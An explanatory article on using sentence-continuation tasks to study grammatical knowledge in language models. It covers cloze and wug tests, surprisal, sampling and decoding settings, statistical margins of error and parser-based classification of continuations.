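# Continuation tasks as a test of grammatical knowledge in language models

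## What is a continuation task, and why use one to study grammar?

A continuation task is an experiment in which a language model or a person receives the opening words of a sentence, called the preamble, and adds more text, called the continuation. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Linguists and computer scientists use continuation tasks to study what these models have learned about grammar. They look at which construction a model continues with, whether the result is well formed, and often how much probability the model assigns to different continuations.

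A speaker who continues the preamble "The keys to the cabinet" with "are on the table" has made the verb agree with "keys", the noun that heads the subject, rather than with the closer singular noun, "cabinet". A speaker who continues with "is on the table" may have matched the verb to the nearest noun, or may know the rule and have made a slip. A single "are" also proves little, since a speaker who used "are" everywhere would get this sentence right too. Experimenters therefore also test "The key to the cabinets", where the verb should be singular. A speaker who uses "are" after the first preamble and "is" after the second, and does the same with many different nouns, is keeping track of the head of the subject. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, trace this agreement task to work by Bock and Miller in 1991 in psycholinguistics,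 the experimental study of how people process language, and credit Linzen and colleagues (2016) with bringing the approach to language models.

### Cloze tests and wugs

Researchers were giving people unfinished sentences long before language models existed. In 1953 Wilson L. Taylor introduced the cloze procedure to measure how readable a text is. He deleted words from a passage and had readers restore them, reasoning that a text is easy if most people can. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for completing a familiar but unfinished pattern. One of Taylor's examples, which McKamey (2006) quotes in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, is "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", where almost everyone supplies "ducks". Psycholinguists now use "cloze probability" to mean the share of people who give a particular word when asked to continue a preamble.

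Filling in "ducks" depends on knowing about birds as well as knowing English, and researchers have argued for decades over what a filled blank measures. As McKamey recounts, Alderson and Bachman objected that deleting every fifth or seventh word removes mostly function words such as "of" and "the", which a reader can restore from the sentence alone. Chihara and colleagues found in 1977 that readers did worse when the sentences of a passage were out of order, which suggests they had been using the wider text, but several later teams found no such difference. McKamey gave nine tests to 48 learners of English and found that scores in grammar and reading predicted cloze scores, while scores on nonverbal closure did not.

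An experimenter who wants to isolate grammar therefore has to choose the gap carefully. Taylor chose his gaps by a mechanical rule. In a passage reproduced in Matuschak's notes on Taylor's “Cloze Procedure” (1953), he distinguished this method from the ordinary sentence-completion test, whose author picks the missing words in advance. A continuation task about grammar is closer to the ordinary test, because the experimenter cuts the sentence just before the point where the grammatical rule applies.

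Jean Berko's wug test of 1958 added a way to rule out memorised answers. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko showed children between four and seven a picture of a bird-like animal and told them, "This is a wug." She then showed them two of the animals and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ___". "Wug" is a nonce word, a word the experimenter invented. A child may have memorised the plural "witches", but not "gutches", the plural of another nonce word in the test.

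Some 91% of the children produced "wugs", but only 36% produced "gutches". The study's clearest comparison is between "glass" and "tass", an invented word that rhymes with it. While 91% of the children gave the correct plural of "glass", only 36% did so for "tass". Many children knew the word "glasses" but not yet the rule behind it. Berko was also cautious about the correct answers, because English has no words that end in a "g" followed by a hissing "s". A child who knew only that plurals take some sort of s-sound would therefore say "wugs" correctly without choosing between the "s" and "z" endings. The invented words "kra", "tor" and "lun" could take either ending, as "hens" and "hence" show, and between 79% and 86% of the children got their plurals right.

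Berko used the answers of twelve adults, rather than a grammar book, as the standard of correctness. The adults mostly agreed, but half of them gave "bang" or "bung" as the past tense of the invented verb "bing", on the model of "ring" and "cling". Berko accepted these irregular answers as well as "binged".

### How a language model continues a text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a string of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same preamble can lead to different continuations.

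The same numbers give a probability for a whole sentence. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

As an invented example, a model might assign "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.03 after "The keys to the cabinet". The remaining 0.67 is spread over "were", "in", "that" and thousands of other tokens. If "missing" has a probability of 0.02 after "are", the continuation "are missing" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006.

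Products of many small numbers are unwieldy, so researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability, and its surprisal is the same number with the sign reversed, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Futrell and colleagues measure surprisal in bits, using base 2 logarithms. In the invented example, "are" has a surprisal of about 1.7 bits and "is" has one of about 5.1. The gap of 3.3 bits corresponds to the tenfold difference in probability.

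Training on prediction alone gives a base model. Developers usually then train it to answer requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant. In a continuation task, a base model given "The keys to the cabinet" will normally continue the sentence, while a chat assistant may instead reply with a question about which cabinet the user means.

### Three versions of the task

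The simplest way to run the experiment is to let the model write freely. The researcher samples many continuations of one preamble and counts how often each construction appears. After "The teacher gave", for instance, a model may produce a double-object dative ("the student a book") or a prepositional dative ("a book to the student"). The target construction is the one the researcher hopes to see. Only free continuations show what a model does when nobody has laid out the options, including things the researcher did not foresee. Berko got free answers of this kind from people. When asked to name a very small wug, half the adults said "wuglet", and others said "wugette" or "wugling". The children said "baby wug" or "teeny wug", and two of them said "wig".

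A speaker who can answer freely can also avoid the form being tested. When Berko tried to elicit the past tense of "rick", a number of children said that yesterday the man "was ricking". When reminded that he had done it only once, they usually answered that once he was ricking. These answers are good English, but they don't show whether the children could have formed "ricked". Similarly, if a model never writes a double-object dative, its continuations don't show whether it could.

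The researcher can remove it by writing the continuations in advance and measuring the probability that the model gives to each. This requires no sampling, and it works even for sentences that a model would hardly ever write, including ungrammatical ones. Futrell and colleagues did this with 23 sets of sentences built on openings like "As the doctor studied the textbook". The word "as" both allows and requires a main clause after the opening. In all four models they tested, which were small by present standards, a main clause such as "the nurse walked into the office" had a lower surprisal when the opening contained "as" than when it did not. But only two of the models gave a significantly higher surprisal to a sentence that contained "as" and ended at "textbook", without a main clause. The other two had apparently learned that "as" allows a main clause but not that it requires one. Finding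 this difference through sampling would take a lot of text, because some of the sentences being compared would rarely appear. Futrell and colleagues concluded that a model needs either a great deal of training text or built-in syntactic structure to represent the requirement in full. One of their own results does not fit that conclusion well, since the model with the most training text, about 800 million tokens, was one of the two that showed no significant increase.

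Scoring is limited too, because it compares only the options the researcher chose, and the model might not have produced any of them. If "are" has a probability of 0.0003 and "is" has a probability of 0.00003, the ratio is still ten to one, but the model would almost never continue with either word.

A researcher can also give the model a written instruction, such as "Complete this sentence" or "Complete this sentence with a prepositional dative". This is the natural way to work with a chat assistant, and the only way if the company that runs it does not release probabilities. An instruction can name the target construction, so it can test whether a model connects a grammatical term with the pattern it stands for. Sampling from a bare preamble and scoring do not test that connection. However, a failure on a written instruction has more possible causes, because the model may lack the construction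 or may have misread the instruction. Answers to written instructions also do not always match the probabilities that the same model assigns directly.

### Grammatical, acceptable and probable

All three versions produce evidence about what a model writes or how probable it makes a string, and neither is the same thing as grammaticality. The classic statement of the difference comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He compared two strings:

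- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, yet any speaker of English recognises the first as a sentence and the second as a list of words. Being grammatical therefore differs from being meaningful. Chomsky argued that it also differs from being probable. Neither string, nor any part of either, was likely ever to have occurred in English conversation, so a statistical model would reject both on the same grounds. Another of his examples is a small continuation task. A speaker may never have heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but knows at once that only "whale" gives a grammatical sentence.

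The statistical models Chomsky had in mind were "n-order statistical approximations to English", as he called them in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956). They choose each word based on a fixed number of words before it. Chomsky pointed out that this window can always be too short. However wide it is, a long enough verb phrase in the gap in "the man who … are here" will keep "man" and "are" from appearing in it together, and every stretch that the window covers will look like good English. "The keys to the cabinet" is a mild case of the same problem, which is why agreement at a distance is a better test than agreement between neighbouring words. A present-day language model conditions on far more text. It also gives some probability to strings that were not in its training data, and can give more to one than to another based on patterns that many words share, so we can no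 longer assume that two unseen sentences must look equally remote.

The conclusion holds up better, because no probability cut-off will separate the sentences of English from the non-sentences. "The keys to the cabinet are on the giraffe" is much less probable than the same sentence with "table", but just as grammatical. Researchers avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, two strings that differ in one grammatical respect and otherwise say nearly the same thing. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives the example "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", from BLiMP, a widely used collection of English minimal pairs. If the model gives "themselves" the higher probability, researchers count the item as correct. The topic and most of the words are the same in both strings, so their effects on the probability largely cancel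 out. Here the strings differ only in the last word, so comparing them amounts to scoring two continuations of the same preamble.

A third notion, acceptability, concerns how people react to a sentence. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) reserves the term "acceptable" for utterances that are "perfectly natural and immediately comprehensible without paper-and-pencil analysis". By that standard, a sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is hardly acceptable. Chomsky still counted it as grammatical, because the ordinary rules for relative clauses produce it and the difficulty comes from the limits of the reader's memory. Experimenters who collect acceptability judgments ask people to rate how natural or well formed a sentence sounds, and must then infer the grammar from those ratings.

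### Using a rule and stating it

Chomsky's distinction between grammatical and acceptable sentences is part of a broader one between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the actual use of that knowledge. Performance also involves false starts, lapses of attention and limits of memory. Linguists can observe only performance and infer competence from it.

He added that speakers need not be aware of the rules they have mastered, and that what they report about their own knowledge may be wrong. Knowledge that shows in use is implicit, and knowledge that a person can state is explicit. Berko's interviews contain examples of children whose use of language differed from their account of it. One child said that a bell "ringed". When Berko corrected this to "rang", the child replied that he had said that, then repeated "It ringed". Others used everyday compounds without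 trouble but had their own explanations for them, such as that an airplane is a plain thing that goes in the air, or that Friday is the day for fried fish.

Continuation tasks aim to test a model's implicit knowledge of grammar. The alternative is a metalinguistic prompt, which asks the model about language, for example whether a sentence is grammatical or what the rule for subject-verb agreement is. A chat assistant can recite that rule because many textbooks and web pages contain it, but this doesn't guarantee that the verbs in its own sentences agree with their subjects. A base model may get the verbs right but give no useful answer when asked why.

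The idea of competence applies only partly to language models. Models don't make errors through distraction, as people do, but random sampling introduces errors of its own. If a model strongly favours "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" but gives "is" a probability of 0.03, "is" will appear in about three of every hundred samples. One ungrammatical continuation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. The probabilities themselves are free of this sampling noise, but they reflect subject matter and word choice as well as grammar.

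Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on syntax in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They sort the methods into behavioural studies, which look at a model's output or its probabilities, and studies of its internal workings. Continuation tasks are behavioural. Probing studies train a small classifier to recover grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it to predict the next word. Mechanistic studies examine the model's components. The most informative of them alter a component and check whether the output changes, which behavioural tests alone cannot do, but only 19% of the studies intervened in this way. Across the published BLiMP results, the average score was 72%, where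 guessing would give 50%. Models did better on agreement than on phenomena that also involve meaning, such as the placement of words like "any" and "ever". These averages come largely from older and smaller models. About 58% of all the results in the review concern BERT, a model from 2018, and its variants, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. Their task is closer to that of Taylor's readers than to that of a speaker who has said "The keys to the cabinet" and must find a verb.

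## How do sampled continuations become a measurement?

To turn sampled continuations into a measurement, a researcher sorts them by grammatical structure and counts how many have each structure. Aina and Linzen (2021) did this in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* with two models that are now mostly of historical interest. One was the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The other was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on 80 million tokens of Wikipedia.

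Their preambles are temporarily ambiguous, meaning that they fit two grammatical analyses until later words rule one out. "The employees understood the contract" might continue with "perfectly", which makes "the contract" the direct object of "understood", or with "would be changed very soon", which makes "the contract" the subject of a new clause. Linguists call a clause in this position a sentential complement, and the choice between the two analyses the NP/S ambiguity, for "noun phrase" and "sentence". Each continuation usually makes clear which analysis it fits.

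### From text to a proportion

Aina and Linzen sampled 100 continuations of each preamble, using the models' probabilities as they stood. They generated 50 tokens at a time with GPT-2 and 30 with the LSTM, and cut the text off at the end of the sentence. They threw out cases where GPT-2 had lengthened the last word of the preamble, for example from "suit" to "suitable". A parser, which is a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, then processed every sentence. If it labelled "contract" as a direct object, the continuation counted as an NP reading, and if it labelled "contract" as a subject, as an S reading. The estimated probability of the S reading is its share of the sample:

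P̂(S | preamble) = (number of continuations with the S reading) / (number of continuations in the sample)

If 27 out of 100 continuations have the S reading, the estimate is 0.27. The hat on the P marks it as an estimate of an exact quantity, which is the total probability of all the continuations that have that reading:

P(S | preamble) = Σ P(c | preamble), summed over every continuation c with the S reading

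Nobody can list all of these continuations. Sampling avoids the need to, because each continuation appears about in proportion to its probability. Even in a small sample, on average at least 98% of the continuations of a preamble were different from one another. A list of a hundred options written in advance would have covered almost none of them.

### Three ambiguities and their cues

The preambles came from earlier reading experiments with people. Aina and Linzen used each in several versions, some of which contain a cue that settles the reading. For the NP/S ambiguity, the cue can come before the critical noun ("The employees understood that the contract"), after it ("The employees understood the contract would"), or in both places. Without a cue, the average share of S readings over 20 preambles was .27 for GPT-2 and .19 for the LSTM. The models mostly continued with the object reading,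 but the share varied a lot between preambles, and for a few the S reading was more common. With any cue, the share of S readings rose to nearly 1.

The NP/Z ambiguity gave more lopsided results. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" can be the object of "left" or the subject of the main clause, as in "the party went on for another hour". The second reading is called Z, for "zero", because "left" has no object. Without a cue, the Z reading's share averaged only .03 for GPT-2 and .04 for the LSTM. A comma after "left", or a verb such as "went" after "party", raised it to 1 or close to 1.

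The third ambiguity comes from words that can be nouns or verbs. "Mary thinks that the pants suit" may be about a suit or about whether the pants suit her. On average, about 40% of the continuations used the verb reading, but the share varied widely between preambles. When a word such as "me" or "is" followed, the continuations almost always fit the reading it required. Replacing "the" with "this" or "these" should also determine the reading, since "suit" must be a noun in "this pants suit" and a verb in "these pants suit", but the models followed this cue less reliably. GPT-2 continued "I know that this desert trains" with "are closed", although "this" cannot go with the plural noun "trains". For some preambles whose determiner required a verb, fewer than half of the continuations used the verb reading.

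Without a cue, an ambiguous preamble has no single correct reading, so the share of .27 describes a preference. With a cue, as in "The employees understood that the contract", only the S reading is grammatical, so the share measures accuracy.

Aina and Linzen concluded that the models keep track of several analyses at once. A similar result from people would be harder to interpret, because 27% could mean that 27 people in a hundred had committed to the S reading and the others to the NP reading. A language model performs the same computation on the preamble every time, and the samples differ only in the random draws that follow. The model's probabilities after "contract" must therefore allow both readings. This does not show that the model contains two separate parse trees. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) still cites the 2021 study,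 along with later work on models' internal activity, as evidence that models can maintain several parses in parallel.

### Sentences that nobody predicted

For the NP/Z preambles with a verb as the only cue, the share of Z readings was close to 1, but when Aina and Linzen read the sentences, they found errors such as "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned." This continuation correctly treats "the tango" as the subject of "began". But "the tango began" should then be the main clause, and the sentence adds another main clause after the comma, as if the opening clause ended there.

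About 25% of GPT-2's continuations in this condition, and 8% of the LSTM's, had this blended structure. When the preamble already contained the comma, the figure was 0.01%. Aina and Linzen interpreted the blends as a lingering effect of the object reading and difficulty finding the boundary between the clauses. The contrast could also have a simpler explanation. The models may have learned that an opening clause with "as" or "once" usually ends in a comma, and supplied one late.

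Scoring would have missed these sentences, because a researcher who measures the surprisal of "began" stops at that word and would hardly think to test "the paparazzi swooned". The formula for the share missed them too, because it depends only on whether "tango" is a subject. To count the blends, Aina and Linzen had to write a separate rule that looked for a comma between the cue verb and a later main verb, with no conjunction after the comma.

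Linguists also judged a sample of 80 GPT-2 sentences for each ambiguity. They found 66% of the NP/S sentences, 61% of the NP/Z sentences and 66% of the noun/verb sentences fully well formed. Ignoring spelling and punctuation errors raised these figures to 75%, 74% and 85%. Even a small risk of error at each token adds up over a long continuation, so these results don't show that GPT-2 lacked the grammar for a third of its sentences. If each token had a 1.5% chance of spoiling the sentence, only 64% of 30-token continuations would be well formed. The errors rarely stopped the linguists from telling which reading a sentence had.

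### Decoding settings

A decoding method turns a model's probabilities into text. The main experiment used pure sampling, which draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Most other methods favour likely tokens, because that tends to produce better text.

Temperature is one way to do this. A model first computes a score z for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives the standard formula with a temperature T:

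P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the top token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every token keeps a nonzero probability at any temperature above 0. But nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that set.

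Nucleus sampling and temperature can both change the share of a reading. As an invented example, suppose that only six tokens can follow "The employees understood the contract". A full stop has a probability of .40 and "because" has .30, and both lead to the NP reading. The other four, "was" (.12), "would" (.08), "had" (.06) and "could" (.04), lead to the S reading, for a total of .30. With a nucleus of .75, only the full stop, "because" and "was" are kept, and the S reading drops to .12/.82, or about 15%. At a temperature of 0.5, it drops to about 9%. The S reading loses share because its probability is spread over several words, each less likely than the full stop or "because".

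Beam search doesn't sample at all. It extends several partial continuations in parallel, keeps the most probable ones at each step, and finally returns the one with the highest total probability. It approximates the most probable continuation as a whole, which greedy decoding can miss by picking a token that leads nowhere good. Aina and Linzen kept 16 candidates at a time and took the best one for each preamble. They compared the methods on the NP/S preambles without cues, with these average shares of S readings:

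| Decoding method | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | .27 | .19 |
| Nucleus .9 | .24 | .18 |
| Nucleus .75 | .23 | .15 |
| Nucleus .6 | .22 | .15 |
| Temperature 0.9 | .24 | .18 |
| Temperature 0.75 | .24 | .15 |
| Temperature 0.6 | .23 | .14 |
| Beam search | .25 | .10 |

With a nucleus of .6, GPT-2's share of S readings falls from .27 to .22, a drop of nearly a fifth with no change to the model. Beam search gives a similar value, .25, but it produces only one continuation per preamble, so this value means that the best continuation had the S reading for 5 of the 20 preambles. A preamble where S had a probability of .45 and one where it had .01 could both count as zero.

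Only pure sampling estimates the model's own probabilities. Other settings are reasonable if the researcher wants to know what kind of text users will see, or wants to exclude unlikely words, for example to look only at the likely verbs. In either case, the results depend on the settings. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, report all of theirs: a temperature of 0.7, a nucleus of 0.92, a limit to the 50 most likely tokens, and a small penalty on repeated tokens. Each setting can change how often a construction appears, so their counts are not directly comparable with counts from pure sampling.

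### How many continuations, and of how many preambles?

A share estimated from a sample has a margin of error. For n continuations of one preamble with an estimated share p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 27 S readings in 100 continuations, the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73/100), or about 0.044. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 9 percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anything from 18% to 36%. Halving the margin takes four times as many continuations.

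A count of zero doesn't show that the model would never produce a reading. If a reading has a true probability of 3%, roughly the average for the Z reading, there is about a 5% chance that it won't appear in 100 continuations.

More continuations only improve the estimate for the preamble they come from. A million continuations of "The employees understood the contract" would show very precisely what a model does after those five words. They would say little about "The scientist proved the theory" or "The owners insured the house", where the verb and the noun may favour a different reading. For a claim about the NP/S ambiguity in general, the preambles are themselves a sample, and the variance of the average has two parts:

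variance ≈ σ²/m + v/(m × n)

Here m is the number of preambles, n is the number of continuations sampled per preamble, σ is the standard deviation of the true shares across preambles, and v is the average of p(1 − p) over the preambles. Raising n shrinks only the term containing v.

Suppose the average share is .27 and σ is .25, an invented but plausible figure. With 20 preambles and 100 continuations each, the margin is about 11 points, and it is still about 11 points with 10,000 continuations each. Spreading the same 2,000 continuations over 80 preambles, with 25 each, cuts the margin to about 6 points. A researcher who treated the 2,000 continuations of 20 preambles as independent observations would report a margin of 2 points, which is far too small.

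Comparing two decoding methods on the same preambles is easier, because differences between the preambles largely cancel out. If every setting used 100 continuations of each of the 20 preambles, as in the main experiment, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 3 points. GPT-2's drop from .27 to .22 is larger than that, but the differences between .24, .23 and .22 are smaller.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, used many items and few draws, sampling only two continuations for each of about 57,000 inputs per model. Ding calculated margins of error with a bootstrap, in which a program draws a new set of items at random from the original set, with some items appearing more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the result. The program repeats this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the finding depends on the particular items.

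### Sorting the continuations

An automatic parser has to resolve the same ambiguities as the model under study, and it can get them wrong. In Aina and Linzen's data, the parser's most common error was labelling a noun as a direct object when a finite verb directly followed it. Treating "the contract" as the object in "understood the contract would be changed" leaves "would" without the subject it needs. Aina and Linzen added a rule that relabelled such nouns as subjects. For the noun/verb ambiguity, they also dropped preambles where the parser failed on the original sentences from the reading experiments, because they expected it to fail on the models' versions too.

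They then compared the automatic labels with the linguists' labels. The two matched in 99% of the NP/S sentences, 95% of the NP/Z sentences and 91% of the noun/verb sentences. Raw percentages can flatter a classifier when one reading dominates. If 97% of continuations have the object reading, a program that always answers "object" is right 97% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

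κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The program that always answers "object" gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Aina and Linzen's kappas were high, at .96, .86 and .83. However, each of the three linguists worked on a different ambiguity, so each kappa measures agreement between one linguist and a parser and doesn't show whether two linguists would have agreed. The check also covered only GPT-2's sentences, and only 20 of the 80 for each ambiguity came from preambles without a cue, where sorting matters most.

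Even a small error rate can produce more false cases of a rare reading than true ones. If the Z reading has a true share of 3% and a parser wrongly assigns 5% of the object readings to it, the measured share will be almost 8%. A hand check should therefore include enough sentences from each condition, and especially enough that the parser assigned to the rare reading.

A chat assistant can replace the parser. Morgan and Flinker (2025), in *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini write sentences for 476 English verbs and GPT-4o label the structure of each sentence. On 300 sentences hand-labelled by a linguist, GPT-4o's labels matched the linguist's 79% of the time, compared with 69% and 59% for two widely used parsers. GPT-4o and the better parser gave the same analysis for only 45% of all the sentences, so the choice of classifier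 can change the outcome considerably. GPT-4o also skipped many sentences when it received more than about a hundred at once, and the researchers had to check that every phrase it listed was in the sentence. They acknowledge that a generator and a classifier from the same model family may share tendencies, which could make the labelling look more successful than it is.

For verbs that allow both an object and a sentential complement, the model's verb preferences still accounted for 47% of the variation in one set of human norms and 39% in another. This match is close enough to help choose verbs for an experiment, but too loose to replace the norms.

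Some continuations fit no category. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025), the researchers sorted continuations by hand according to which of two people they were about. One model continued "Janet wanted Kate. She" with "to join her at the party that night", which makes no sense as a sentence about either woman. LLaMA-8B produced the most ambiguous and nonsensical continuations. A parser returns an analysis for such strings anyway, whereas a person can mark them as unclear. If the researcher discards them, each category's share describes only the continuations that could be classified, so the number discarded belongs in the results.

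Ding first gave the models a garden-path sentence, one that leads readers towards the wrong analysis, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The models then continued the fragment "While the nurse washed", and rules based on parts of speech sorted the continuations by whether "washed" had an object. Ding used these rules instead of a full parser because sentences without commas mislead a parser. The rules were right on 1,063 of 1,066 sentences with known structure. They were slightly less accurate on the models' own text, where one annotator checked 180 continuations and found that 27 to 29 of every 30 "object" labels and 29 of every 30 "no object" labels were correct.

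A count of continuations can mislead even when each one is labeled correctly. In an earlier experiment, people produced more objects after a garden-path sentence than after the same sentence with a comma. Seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models in Ding's study did the reverse, with a difference of 17.6 points for Llama-3.1-70B. This happened because up to 29% of the continuations after a garden-path sentence were garden-path sentences themselves, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried", compared with at most 2.4% after a sentence with a comma. The rules correctly recorded that "washed" has no object in these sentences, but the models had copied the missing comma as well as the structure. The people had spoken their answers, without punctuation. Once Ding removed the garden-path continuations, all 12 models produced more objects after a garden-path sentence, as people do. Pucci, Li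 and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, study the same kind of carry-over in dative completions.

### Sampling and surprisal compared

Scoring takes much less computation than sampling, so Aina and Linzen checked whether it gives the same result. For each NP/S pair, they measured how much higher the surprisal of a word like "would" was after "The employees understood the contract" than after "The employees understood that the contract". If a model gives the S reading a high probability even without "that", leaving the word out should make little difference. As expected, the rise in surprisal was smaller for pairs with a larger share of S continuations, with a rank correlation of −.70 for GPT-2 and −.81 for the LSTM. These values are rough because there were only 20 pairs, and for GPT-2 anything from about −.4 to −.9 would be plausible.

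This level of agreement supports both methods, but they are not interchangeable. Surprisal is exact, takes a single pass through the model and needs no parser, so it suits large comparisons where the researcher knows which word matters. But the result depends on that word, and interpreting it requires a matching sentence without the ambiguity. Sampling works on a single preamble, including one that already contains a cue, and researchers can then turn a pattern they find, such as the blended sentences, into an item for scoring.

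### Newer models

Researchers can repeat the procedure exactly only if they can set the preamble and the decoding. Open-weight models allow this, and Ding sampled from 12 of them, with up to 70 billion parameters, at temperature 1 and without truncation. Many commercial models do not. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a user supplies the beginning of the model's reply, and users must leave out the temperature and truncation settings. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists temperature, nucleus sampling and log probabilities as unsupported, although a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is switched off. Without these controls, researchers have to ask for a continuation in words, and the shares then reflect the instruction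 and the provider's settings as well as the model.

The best-supported GPT-2 result is that an object reading can leave traces after later words have ruled it out. Ding compared garden-path sentences with controls matched for punctuation and verb, and found that the garden-path sentences raised the share of object continuations in 11 of the 12 models, by 5 points on average. This effect appears in the next sentence rather than in a blended sentence, but it is also evidence that the object reading lingers, and it extends to much larger models. However, Ding's fragments stop at the verb, so they give no new values to compare with GPT-2's shares of .27 and .03, each of which is based on only 20 preambles.

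The share of well-formed sentences is the result least likely to carry over to other models. Gude and colleagues gave models a headline and the first three words of a news article, then analysed the paragraphs they wrote with a formal grammar of English. Text from newer instruction-tuned models was easier for the grammar to parse than text from older base models. It was also less varied in its constructions, and human journalists were more varied than any of the models. Instruction tuning may not be the cause of these differences, since the newer models also had different training data and were given a longer prompt. Still, the differences are a reason not to assume that a chat assistant's shares match its base model's. An assistant that uses a narrower range of constructions may hardly ever produce the less common reading, even if its base model gave that reading a substantial probability.

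## How can a model be led to use the target construction, and what does it mean if it does not?

Most preambles can be continued grammatically in several ways. If the target construction never appears, the model may not have learned it, or may just favour one of the alternatives, as when the children in Berko's study avoided the past tense of "rick".

Chat assistants have strong preferences of this kind. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that ChatGPT makes limited use of passive verbs, pronouns and adverbs, and that prompting reduces some of its differences from human writers only marginally. Yet ChatGPT readily puts a sentence into the passive on request, so its limited use of the passive does not show that it cannot form one. Chat assistants also overuse some constructions. In a study that *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated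 Content* (2025) summarises, researchers gave models 500 words of human text and asked for 500 more. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the door open", two to five times as often as people did, while base versions of Llama came closer to human writing.

To tell whether a model lacks the target construction or just tends to use another, a researcher has to make the construction harder to avoid. The researcher can cut the preamble at a point where nothing else fits, put examples before the preamble, or explicitly ask for the construction, but each method also changes what the experiment measures.

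### Preambles that require the construction

The preamble "The more she practised," calls for a comparative correlative. This construction has two halves, each starting with "the" and a comparative, and it expresses that one thing varies with another. "The better she played" and "the less she enjoyed it" are both good continuations. "She played better" means almost the same as the first, but it is ungrammatical here, so a model cannot avoid the construction by rephrasing the thought.

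Where the prompt ends affects what the model can grammatically write next. After "The more", a model can write "experienced player won". After "The more she practised" without the comma, it can continue with "the sonata" and delay the second half. Even after the comma, it can insert an aside, as in "The more she practised, her teacher noticed, the better she played". A researcher should therefore look at the whole continuation and not only at the next word. A continuation that starts with "the" can still be wrong, as in "the audience left".

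Scoring works here too. Let D be the preference for the correlative continuation after a given preamble:

D(preamble) = log P("the better she played" | preamble) − log P("she played better" | preamble)

After "When she practised more,", the plain clause is correct and the correlative clause is not. A model that has learned the construction should therefore have a much higher D after "The more she practised," than after "When she practised more,". Suppose D is 5 bits after "The more she practised," and −13 bits after "When she practised more,", so changing the preamble changes D by 18 bits. The same two continuations follow both preambles, so the effects of their length and word frequency largely cancel out.

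The drawback is that the preamble already contains half of the construction. A model may have learned that "The more" and a comma lead to "the" and a comparative, without having learned what the pattern means. *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (Weissweiler and colleagues, 2022) tested form and meaning separately in the models of the time. Its test strings included genuine correlatives and lookalikes such as "The longer seven shoot the women without stopping", where "the longer seven" is a noun phrase. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) recounts that a classifier could easily separate the two kinds using the models' internal activity, but no model beat chance on questions that depended on the construction's meaning. Those models are old now, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it does show that a model can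 distinguish the construction's form without understanding its meaning, and a continuation of "The more she practised," mainly tests form.

Many constructions have no such preamble. The prompt "The teacher gave the student" almost has to be followed by a noun phrase, which makes the sentence a double-object dative. But by naming the student before the thing given, the researcher has already made the choice that the experiment was supposed to observe.

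A preamble can also require a continuation that is hard to produce. In *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) gave two LSTMs preambles like "The author who the editor". A grammatical continuation needs two verb phrases, one for the editor and one for the author, as in "disliked sent in the manuscript". They also used preambles with a second relative clause inside the first, like "The manuscript that the author who the editor", which need three verb phrases, as in "disliked sent in was of low quality".

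They sampled nine continuations of each of 20 preambles for each version and each model, 720 in all, and judged them by hand. A continuation counted as grammatical if it had the right number of verb phrases and each verb agreed with its subject in number, regardless of errors elsewhere. They excluded continuations that they could not judge because the model had produced its placeholder for an unknown word.

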